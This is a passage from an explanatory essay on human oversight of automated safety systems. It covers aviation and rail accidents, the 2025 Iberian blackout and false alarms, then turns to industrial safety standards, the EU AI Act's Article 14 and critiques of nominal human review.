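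According to the international public transport association UITP, there were 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities by 2018, with about 1,000 kilometres of track. Serious accidents on these lines have been rare, but they do happen. In 1993, a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In 2022, a passenger in Shanghai died after becoming trapped between a train and the platform doors.

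In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an automatic train collided with an empty train that a worker was driving manually, injuring more than 200 people. The manually driven train had lost some of the protection that normally keeps trains apart. An automated line can therefore be at its most dangerous when a person steps in to deal with a fault.

Lines with drivers have had deadlier accidents. In Valencia in 2006, a metro train took a curve too fast and derailed, killing 43 people. But automatic speed control, which many lines with drivers have, could have prevented that accident with the driver still on board. Driverless lines also tend to be newer, with better signals and more platform doors. A lower accident rate on driverless lines would therefore not prove that removing the driver made them safer.

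Punctuality is just as hard to compare. Copenhagen's driverless metro typically reports that 98% to 99% of planned departures run. That is a good record, but the city has no metro with drivers to compare it with, and other operators may count late trains or shortened journeys differently. An old line with crowded platforms would probably do worse with or without drivers.

A few cities have run driverless trains and trains with drivers on the same track. Nuremberg did so from 2008 until early 2010, and Paris did while it converted Line 1, from late 2011 to the end of 2012. The trains shared stations, passengers and weather, so comparing them avoids many of the differences between cities. But the driverless trains were also newer, and staff were still learning to run them. Serious accidents are so rare on both kinds of train that a year or two of mixed running provides almost no evidence about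 deaths, though it can provide some about delays.

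## What accident and false-alarm investigations found

Serious accidents are often too rare for reliable statistics, but investigators can often reconstruct a single one second by second from flight recorders, radio recordings and control-room logs. They can learn what the sensors measured, what the people on duty knew and how long they had to act.

### Boeing 737 MAX: a stop that lasted five seconds

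Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The software relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. If a sensor measured too high an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

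According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the aircraft had two angle sensors, but a high reading from either could trigger MCAS. Pilots could reverse MCAS's push with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed again five seconds later. Another pair of switches cut off the tail's electric trim motor.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and MCAS pushed again. Later in the flight, it pushed more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push until the last few, which they only partly reversed,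 and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots were supervising the system and had a working control to stop it, but each use gave them only a few seconds' relief. They had to work out the cause of the problem while dealing with its effects.

A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down pushes, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain turned off the trim motor with the cut-off switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's list of what he reported omits the repeated nose-down pushes, which the next crew most needed to know about.

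Nine days after the crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, told pilots to use the cut-off switches and leave them off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, after their left sensor jumped to 59 degrees above the right one. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests somebody had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

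Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unintended MCAS activation and respond immediately. It tested this in a simulator by moving the horizontal stabiliser as MCAS would, but it left out the stall warning and conflicting instrument readings that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor also causes. Its test pilots therefore didn't have to diagnose several problems at once, as the accident crews did.

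A better pilot response could have saved both aircraft, as the earlier Lion Air flight shows, but comparing the two sensors would have been a more dependable safeguard. A computer can detect a 20-degree disagreement in a fraction of a second. Boeing's revised MCAS software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, stays off when the sensors disagree by 5.5 degrees or more, and pushes the nose down only once for each high reading. Pilots lose MCAS when a sensor fails, but that is much less dangerous than having to counter its repeated nose-down commands.

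### Air France 447: handing over without a diagnosis

Early on 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Unlike the automation on the 737 MAX, which kept acting on a bad reading, the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit, so two copilots were in charge.

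The crew then made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", according to the French investigators, the BEA, quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft went from cruising flight to the sea in less than four and a half minutes, Flight Safety Foundation reports. All 228 people on board died.

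The copilot took the controls within seconds, which was a fast takeover by the measure used in the driving experiments. The crew then failed to work out what was wrong. They had no better measurement of speed than the autopilot because both relied on the same frozen probes, a common-cause failure. They could still have flown safely without a speed reading, because an airliner in level flight stays at a safe speed if the pilots hold a known nose angle and engine power. But according to AVweb, the copilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

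According to the NTSB, the BEA concluded that the series of failure messages on the aircraft's displays did not let the crew identify the blocked probes quickly or connect the messages to the right procedure. The stall warning was also confusing because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and it could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

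Leaving the autopilot on would have been unsafe because it would have been steering by false speeds. It might have helped if the flight computer had held the last steady nose angle and power for half a minute, while announcing that the speed readings had failed, before handing over control. The readings recovered within about a minute, so even a short pause would have lasted through much of the fault. Fitting better probes would have been simpler still. AVweb notes that the authorities already knew about the icing problem but had not required airlines to replace the probes.

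### Überlingen: climb or descend

Most airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates whether they will come too close. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend", and the pilots then fly the manoeuvre.

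On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing paths. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, gives the times:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear the TCAS traffic warning |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
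| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; Tupolev starts down |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | Boeing crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing crew began to follow their TCAS advisory within about two seconds. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot at the controls briefly pulled back, which stopped the descent from steepening. Then the controller repeated his instruction to descend, and the pilot pushed forward again. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

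TCAS had better information than the controller, who noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart and did not know what TCAS had advised. He also told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a night-time practice that the Swiss air navigation company had tolerated for years.

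If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, or somewhat less, since TCAS might not then have advised the Boeing to descend faster. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other did the opposite, which shows that coordinated instructions can be more dangerous than none if only one crew follows them.

The Tupolev crew's decision is easier to understand given that pilots normally have to follow a controller's instructions. According to Albright (2012), US rules clearly put TCAS first, but the rules of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, did not cover conflicts between TCAS and a controller. BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Such a conflict had already nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001. Albright reports that a trainee controller's instruction contradicted TCAS, and two Japan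 Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board missed each other by 35 feet.

ICAO clarified the rule in November 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over. This matches TCAS's design. The BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, described TCAS as "a semi-automatic system which shall serve as a last line of defence", and said the only procedure after an advisory is to follow it.

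Pilots still fly the manoeuvre under this rule, but they no longer have to choose between two instructions with half a minute left. Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that can fly the manoeuvre itself.

### The Iberian blackout: 84 seconds

The Überlingen crews had enough time to follow a simple rule. Spanish grid operators had more time on 28 April 2025, but their task was harder. More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power that day after the voltage rose too high and power stations disconnected to avoid damage.

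Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Spanish operators can lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They connect these coils to the grid and disconnect them by hand.

In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes of several minutes each. The operators followed a protocol agreed with their French counterparts, which included cutting exports and reconnecting power lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that reconnecting 11 lines helped calm the swings but worsened the high voltage. Each line then carried less current, so it absorbed less reactive power. The operators had also disconnected some reactors when the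 swings pulled the voltage down.

The table combines times from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the European investigation by the association of grid operators, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
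| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. According to ENTSO-E, manual switching was too slow for the operators to connect the rest in time, though the briefing gives no figure for the delay. They had 57 seconds between the start of the rise and the first large disconnection. If an operator needed half a minute to notice the trend and another half minute to choose and connect a reactor, the first one would have come on just after the Granada transformer was lost. If the operator had taken six and a half minutes to notice, diagnose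 and act, like the tank operator in the earlier calculation, the reactor would have come on five minutes after the grid went down.

The voltage would not have made the danger obvious. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), within the normal European limit of 420 kV. Operators also could not see what most rooftop solar panels were doing. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reprints part of the final report, reports that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds. European incident rules count a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

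However, counting from 12:32 may be too lenient on the people in charge. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) stresses that the voltage rise was not unexpected. The first swings had started 29 minutes earlier, and operators had carried out more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). The number of scheduled power stations able to control voltage was also the lowest recorded in 2025. Operators had time to prepare larger reserves, even if they had no time to respond once the final rise began.

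Automatic equipment also made things worse. Protective devices at some generators disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without the short delay that would have let a spike pass. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when their output fell, regardless of the voltage. The automatic load-shedding scheme worked as intended, but its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers raised the voltage further.

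The expert panel therefore recommended more than faster switching. According to Power Magazine, its recommendations include automatic control of shunt reactors, generators that adjust to the voltage, and checks on protection settings. The panel also wants Spain to keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV instead of allowing up to 435 kV, and wants emergency schemes that can detect a rapid voltage rise. The recommendations are voluntary. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes the reactor recommendation more cautiously, as a call for detailed analysis and, where appropriate, a common European approach.

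Automatic voltage control probably would have done better. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Bialek points out that Portugal, which requires wind and solar plants to help control voltage automatically, had no voltage problem until Spain's collapse brought it down. But a fast response isn't enough. Some transformers that adjust voltage automatically have deliberate delays so that they don't react to every fluctuation. An automatic reactor would need similar precautions on a morning when the voltage was already swinging.

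### Three false alarms

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system detected what looked like an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons presumably have someone like Petrov in mind.

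Petrov said in later interviews that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than the five missiles the system had detected. Ground radar had also not confirmed them. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket exhaust. Petrov was an approver, but he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites.

The low base rate of attacks also supported his judgment. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, an alarm would have had only about a 1% chance of being real. Both rates are invented, and the tension of 1983 would have raised the chance of an attack, but the alarm would have needed to be extremely reliable to justify belief by itself. A rule requiring satellites and radar to agree would have led to the same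 conclusion regardless of who was on duty.

Keating contrasts Petrov with an incident that CNN reported in September 2026. The US military was preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst, using AI, had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Planes were already in the air when somebody discovered the error. It is not known how the analyst used the AI or how the error was found. The people planning the operation were in the loop, but unlike Petrov, they seem to have had little reason at first to doubt the analyst's report.

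On 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false missile alert, although no sensor had detected a missile. According to MPR News (2018), a supervisor had started an unannounced missile drill during a shift change by phoning the officers coming on duty. The recorded message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill", and the officer believed it.

The officer who sent the false missile alert did not need anyone else to confirm it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. A missile from North Korea would take roughly 20 minutes to arrive, so a 30-second check would have used about 2.5% of that time. A second officer who had heard the same phone call might have made the same mistake, so a much better check would have been to call back the military command, which would know whether its sensors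 had detected a launch.

The correction was slow. The US Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* places the first official social media announcement 13 minutes after the alert. A correction through the alert system took 38 minutes. The Hawaii agency had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert, so its staff had to work one out while people were taking shelter.

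On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's automated earthquake warning system, warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The warnings went out through phones' emergency alerts and an app, and reached the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). Reuters' *Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* (2025) reported that this was probably the first time the agency had announced a non-existent earthquake.

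USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres corrupted the readings from three of them. The fourth was broken, and the fifth had picked up city noise. Because three of the five stations shared a single fault, their agreement was weaker confirmation than it appeared. The software's checks for false signals were not good enough to catch this combination.

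An official told FOX 5 DC that staff, who are on watch around the clock, checked the data after the alert went out and withdrew the report. The agency then announced on social media that the alerts were cancelled.

Requiring human approval beforehand would have prevented this false alarm, but it would also have made the system useless close to an earthquake, where warnings matter most. Strong shaking travels at about 3.5 kilometres a second, so people 35 kilometres from a real earthquake have about ten seconds before it reaches them, less the time needed to detect it. San Francisco is about 300 kilometres from Carson City, so shaking would take well over a minute to arrive. That is too little time for a careful human check, but enough for software to wait for readings from more stations before warning people so far away. Close to the source, an automatic warning with a quick human correction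 still seems the better choice, since most people lose only a few minutes to a false alarm.

### What accident reports leave out

The earlier Lion Air crew dealt with the MCAS fault successfully, but their flight probably would have attracted little attention if the same aircraft hadn't crashed on its next flight. Investigators write far more about failures than successes, so accident reports can't show how often people prevent accidents.

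Accident reports alone can't show how often crews handle faults safely, because they leave out the successes. Suppose one type of aircraft develops 1,000 dangerous faults and its crews deal safely with 900, while another develops 200 and its crews deal safely with 100. Each type produces 100 accident reports, although the first set of crews succeeded 90% of the time and the second only half the time. The same problem applies to machines, since crews who follow TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, and miss each other by a safe distance rarely make the news.

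Famous successes mislead in the opposite direction, by making human judgment look more reliable than the evidence shows. People remember Petrov because he was right when the stakes were very high. Officers who correctly dismissed less dramatic alarms are forgotten, as are those who passed on false alarms that somebody else stopped. The details of Petrov's case also rest largely on his own later account. His case shows that a person can correct a warning system, but a single case can't be used to estimate how often people do so.

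Hindsight also makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. If the missiles had been real, Petrov would have reasoned the same way, and he would be remembered for ignoring a working alarm. At Überlingen, TCAS was right, but the Tupolev crew knew only that its instructions conflicted with the controller's and that they had seconds to choose.

The alternatives proposed for each accident also benefit from hindsight. A safeguard is easy to design once the details of the fault are known, but nobody has seen the accidents that the safeguard might cause. For example, a second officer in Hawaii might delay a real warning. The simulations for the Iberian blackout are stronger evidence than most of these proposals because the panel could test changes on a model of the grid, but they still depend on incomplete data. Bialek notes that the causes of many disconnections remain unknown.

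Who writes the report also matters. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) shows that the expert panel included a member from Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, although experts from unaffected countries led it. Red Eléctrica said afterwards that it "did not fail". Two power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, which drew attention to the number of manual switching actions. Bialek reports that in April 2026 Spain's competition regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and power companies. This is a reason to be careful with any single account of which failure mattered most, though it doesn't make the timings wrong.

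"Human error" is often the least informative part of an investigation's findings. The NTSB cites an FAA handbook that defines "pilot error" as any action or decision by the pilot that contributed to an accident. Under a definition this broad, someone whose job is to catch other people's mistakes can be at fault whenever one gets through. The engineers who let MCAS act on one sensor also made a human decision, but they made it years earlier and outside the cockpit.

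Public explanations of the Hawaii alert changed as investigators learned more. At first, the explanation was that an employee had picked the wrong menu item. The FCC then found that the employee had believed the threat was real, and Global News' *Hawaii at fault for false emergency missile alert, not employee* (2018) reported that the FCC blamed the state. Hawaii's own investigators listed "insufficient management controls, poor computer software design, and human factors", according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Dismissing the employee would not have changed the drill script or the fact that one person could send an alert alone.

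Blaming the last person involved had much worse consequences after the Überlingen collision. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the crash killed the controller. The BFU's report, published that May, listed the controller's late instruction among the immediate causes. It also listed the fact that management had tolerated one controller working alone at night, which would have put anyone on that shift in the same position.

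## What safety standards and laws expect of the person

After an accident, blame often falls on the person nearest the controls, even though safety standards limit how much a plant may rely on that person. Committees of engineers, operators and regulators write these standards, often in response to accidents. The rules reflect expert judgement, and experiments and accident records support some of their assumptions better than others.

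### How much credit an alarm can earn

IEC 61511, the main international standard for automatic protection in process plants, grades protections by safety integrity level. A level 1 protection fails between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100 when needed, and a level 2 protection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. An ordinary control system, not built to the standard, must be assumed to fail at least 1 time in 10. Most alarms run on such a system, so an alarm and the operator who answers it can together be credited with reducing accident frequency by at most a factor of ten.

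Suppose a tank would overflow once in ten years without protection, and the target is once in 10,000 years. Protection must then make overflows 1,000 times less frequent. The alarm provides a factor of 10, and the remaining factor of 100 must come from something else, usually an automatic trip. If a fault in the controller caused the overfilling, an alarm that runs on the same controller does not count toward this reduction.

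A company can claim a lower failure rate for its operators, but must then treat the alarm as part of the safety system and include the operator's reliability in the calculation. EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide to alarms, advises against claiming a failure rate below 1 in 100 for any operator action, however simple. Some of the fuel-site studies after Buncefield claimed a rate of 1 in 1,000.

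ISA-18.2, the American standard for managing alarms, deals with whether the operator can respond. It defines an alarm as a signal that needs a timely response, so a signal that calls for no action should not be an alarm. For each alarm, staff record the likely cause, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long the operator has. If the time is too short for a person to respond, the alarm can't be the safeguard, and the designers need an automatic trip or a safer process.

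Under the standard's target rates, about six alarms an hour per operator is likely to be acceptable, and about twelve is the most an operator can manage. If every alarm took 6.5 minutes, as in the earlier tank example, six would take 39 minutes and twelve would take 78. An operator could therefore handle twelve an hour only if most were quick to deal with.

Alarms in a real emergency can far exceed either rate. Two operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994. Nobody can diagnose a fault at 25 alarms a minute, so an operator's response in that position probably deserves no credit as a safeguard.

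The limit of 1 in 10 seems about right for a clear alarm with a simple response and plenty of time. It looks optimistic for a difficult diagnosis, since one of the standard methods for estimating human error starts at a rate of 0.16 for complex tasks, before allowing for time pressure. For petrol tanks, the official Buncefield investigators recommended automatic overfill protection, physically and electrically separate from the tank's gauge, rather than reliance on an alarm.

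### Thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators set a minimum time before a plant's safety design may rely on action by the operators. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association expects automatic or passive systems to handle the first 30 minutes after something goes wrong, and wants a specific justification for any action that operators must take sooner. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets the minimum by adding separate allowances for diagnosis and for operating the controls.

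Thirty minutes is a convention, but a sensible one. With the tank operator's median response of four minutes and the same spread as before, about 9% of responses take longer than ten minutes and about 0.2% take longer than 30, so allowing more than 30 minutes would prevent few additional late responses.

Extra time helps an operator much less when the information is bad. The stuck level indicators in the simulator studies would have misled a crew for as long as it trusted them, and at Buncefield two and a half hours were not enough. A time rule therefore needs a second rule requiring independent instruments. Reactor protection systems usually meet this second rule by applying voting logic to several sensors.

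Operators can also stop a protection that is working correctly. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically within minutes. The operators then cut it back because a gauge reading led them to think there was too much water in the system. The reactor was actually losing water through a stuck valve, and about half the core melted.

The International Atomic Energy Agency now requires designers to assess whether operators could make an accident worse by making a wrong diagnosis. Under IEEE 603, an American standard for reactor safety systems, a protective action must run to completion once started, and operators must take a further, deliberate step to reset it.

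Limiting the supervisor's power to stop an automatic protection makes sense only when the protection relies on several sensors and leads towards a safe state. A reactor shutdown meets both conditions. In the 737 MAX crashes, MCAS relied on one sensor and pushed the aircraft towards the ground, so the crews needed to stop it permanently.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. This oversight is mainly meant to address risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among those requirements.

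The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page names five things that the provider must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The evidence supports some of these expectations better than others:

| What the overseer should be able to do | Evidence that people can |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies | Busy people caught about a third of the faults that a steadily performing routine missed |
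| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and instructions do not prevent the bias |
| Interpret the output correctly | Radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Hotline staff did this well with information of their own; online participants intervened least when the machine was furthest off |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Possible for a tank or a train, but not for an aircraft in flight |

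The second expectation is the weakest because a provider can meet it with a warning in the manual, and an overseer who is fully aware of the bias may still follow the machine. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anybody acts on it, with exceptions in policing and border control. Both people can still make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred image.

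Article 14 sets no minimum response time. It requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which could include a time limit, but the provider has to work one out. It focuses on people who watch, approve or stop a system. It does not require systems to accept facts from people, such as a report that a sensor is away for repair, although some of the best evidence for human involvement supports this role.

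A stop button needs particular care where the AI itself provides the protection. Stopping a system that prevents overflows could leave the tank without overflow protection. The words "safe state" help because they mean the provider must decide what should happen to the tank as well as to the software.

Article 26 puts the other half of the duty on the organisation that uses the system, which must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. At Buncefield, where supervisors were overworked, this duty might have mattered more than anything a provider could build into the software.

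### Which systems the law covers, and from when

Article 14 covers fewer safety systems than its wording suggests, because the Act does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people. This excludes a simple level trip and probably MCAS.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) describes three conditions for this category in the European Commission's draft guidelines. The system must be a safety component. It must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or a utility (electricity, gas, heating or water). The organisation using it must also be officially designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, so a system that meets the first two conditions still falls outside the category if an undesignated water company uses it.

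Examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance show where the line falls:

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights after monitoring the traffic | Yes |
| Recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects grid anomalies for an operator to check | No |
| Warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No |
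| Patrols a heating plant with robots that can only detect problems | No |

The third and fourth systems are hard to tell apart. For the fifth, the European Commission reasons that a wrong warning causes no outage, and that the warning is only one of several precautions. The Commission considers false alarms here but neglects failures to warn. Operators who come to rely on the warnings may stop looking for trouble themselves, as people did in the complacency experiments. It is also odd that an operator's check can help take a system outside the scope of the law meant to make such checks effective.

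The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), may narrow this gap. It defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. Software used only for convenience or better performance does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A grid warning system that operators had come to depend on might meet the second test even if it did not meet the first.

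Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards were not ready, and the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

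McCann FitzGerald points out that the rules do not apply to systems already in use before the first of those dates unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. Infrastructure often stays in service for decades, so much of the AI that operators install before December 2027 could remain outside Article 14 for a long time.

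The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. According to the law firm Cooley, AI in machines will instead follow the EU's machinery rules, and the Commission must add suitable health and safety requirements to them. Cars, aircraft and trains already had a similar arrangement. Most of the driverless vehicles and aircraft systems that have produced evidence on human oversight are therefore covered by other laws, which may suit them better because transport regulators already consider timescales of seconds.

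### AI in control rooms

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, issued joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. They also want systems to be able to fail without disrupting the plant, and operators to keep enough skill to run it manually.

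This fits the evidence better than simply requiring a human in the loop, because it prepares for when the AI is wrong or missing. Bainbridge's warning about lost skills applies directly. But the principles are voluntary, and keeping people in practice costs money every year, even though the failure they are practising for may never happen.

Staffing is moving in the opposite direction. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to gradually displace human labour in American critical infrastructure, leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks they still struggle with. They want precautions now, before changing course becomes too difficult.

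The forecast is a judgement, but the dependence it describes is already visible. The grid increasingly needs AI, which needs electricity and telecommunications. In a blackout, both could fail together, just when the utility wanted its staff to take over by hand. A plan that relies on manual control works only if the utility still employs enough people who know how to do it.

### The case against required oversight

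Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. In a 2022 article quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he argued that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, requiring oversight does harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed system, point to the official who reviews it, and avoid answering for the results.

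Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review both before the system went into use. Process engineers already do something similar when they have to justify the credit they claim for an operator.

Wilson and colleagues call the misuse of such reassurance "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They see a legal incentive for it, because some rights under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. A company that adds a nominal reviewer may therefore deprive the people affected of those rights. They advise asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. Waymo's confidential figures on how often remote workers change a car's plan would be good evidence to examine first.

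In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description closely. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman crossing the road. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the accident investigators' timings to trace what went wrong. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a junction, and spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact.

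The average driver in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds, so the warning came too late to help. But Uber's driver had been looking down for the six seconds before the impact, reportedly at a phone, and an attentive driver might well have braked. Uber expected its drivers to hover over the wheel and brake for long periods without touching them. Vigilance research suggests few people can keep this up.

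Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. They did not charge Uber, which had settled with the victim's family. Elish's argument holds even if the driver was partly at fault, as long as the driver took more of the blame than their share of control warranted, and that seems to be the case here.

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues took a stricter position. They argued that algorithmic tools should normally not be used for high-stakes and safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people, because people relax when a machine is usually right. This inattention is dangerous when the machine still needs supervision.

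A rough calculation suggests that this is slightly too strict for backups. Suppose a person working alone misses 5% of dangers but, when supervising a machine, catches only a third of the dangers it misses. The pair does better than the person alone as long as the machine misses less than 7.5% of dangers, so the machine could be slightly worse than the person. If the supervisor catches nothing, the machine has to be better than the person, as Zerilli and colleagues would expect. The pooled experiments on joint decisions also found gains where the person was the better judge, but they did not test people who spent months watching a machine that rarely failed.

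### Counting the questions a machine asks

Chiodo and colleagues try to define "human in the loop" precisely using a tool from the theory of computation. They treat the system as a program that can pause, ask a person a question and continue with the answer. A question is real only if different answers can lead to different sets of results, and the power to halt the program doesn't count.

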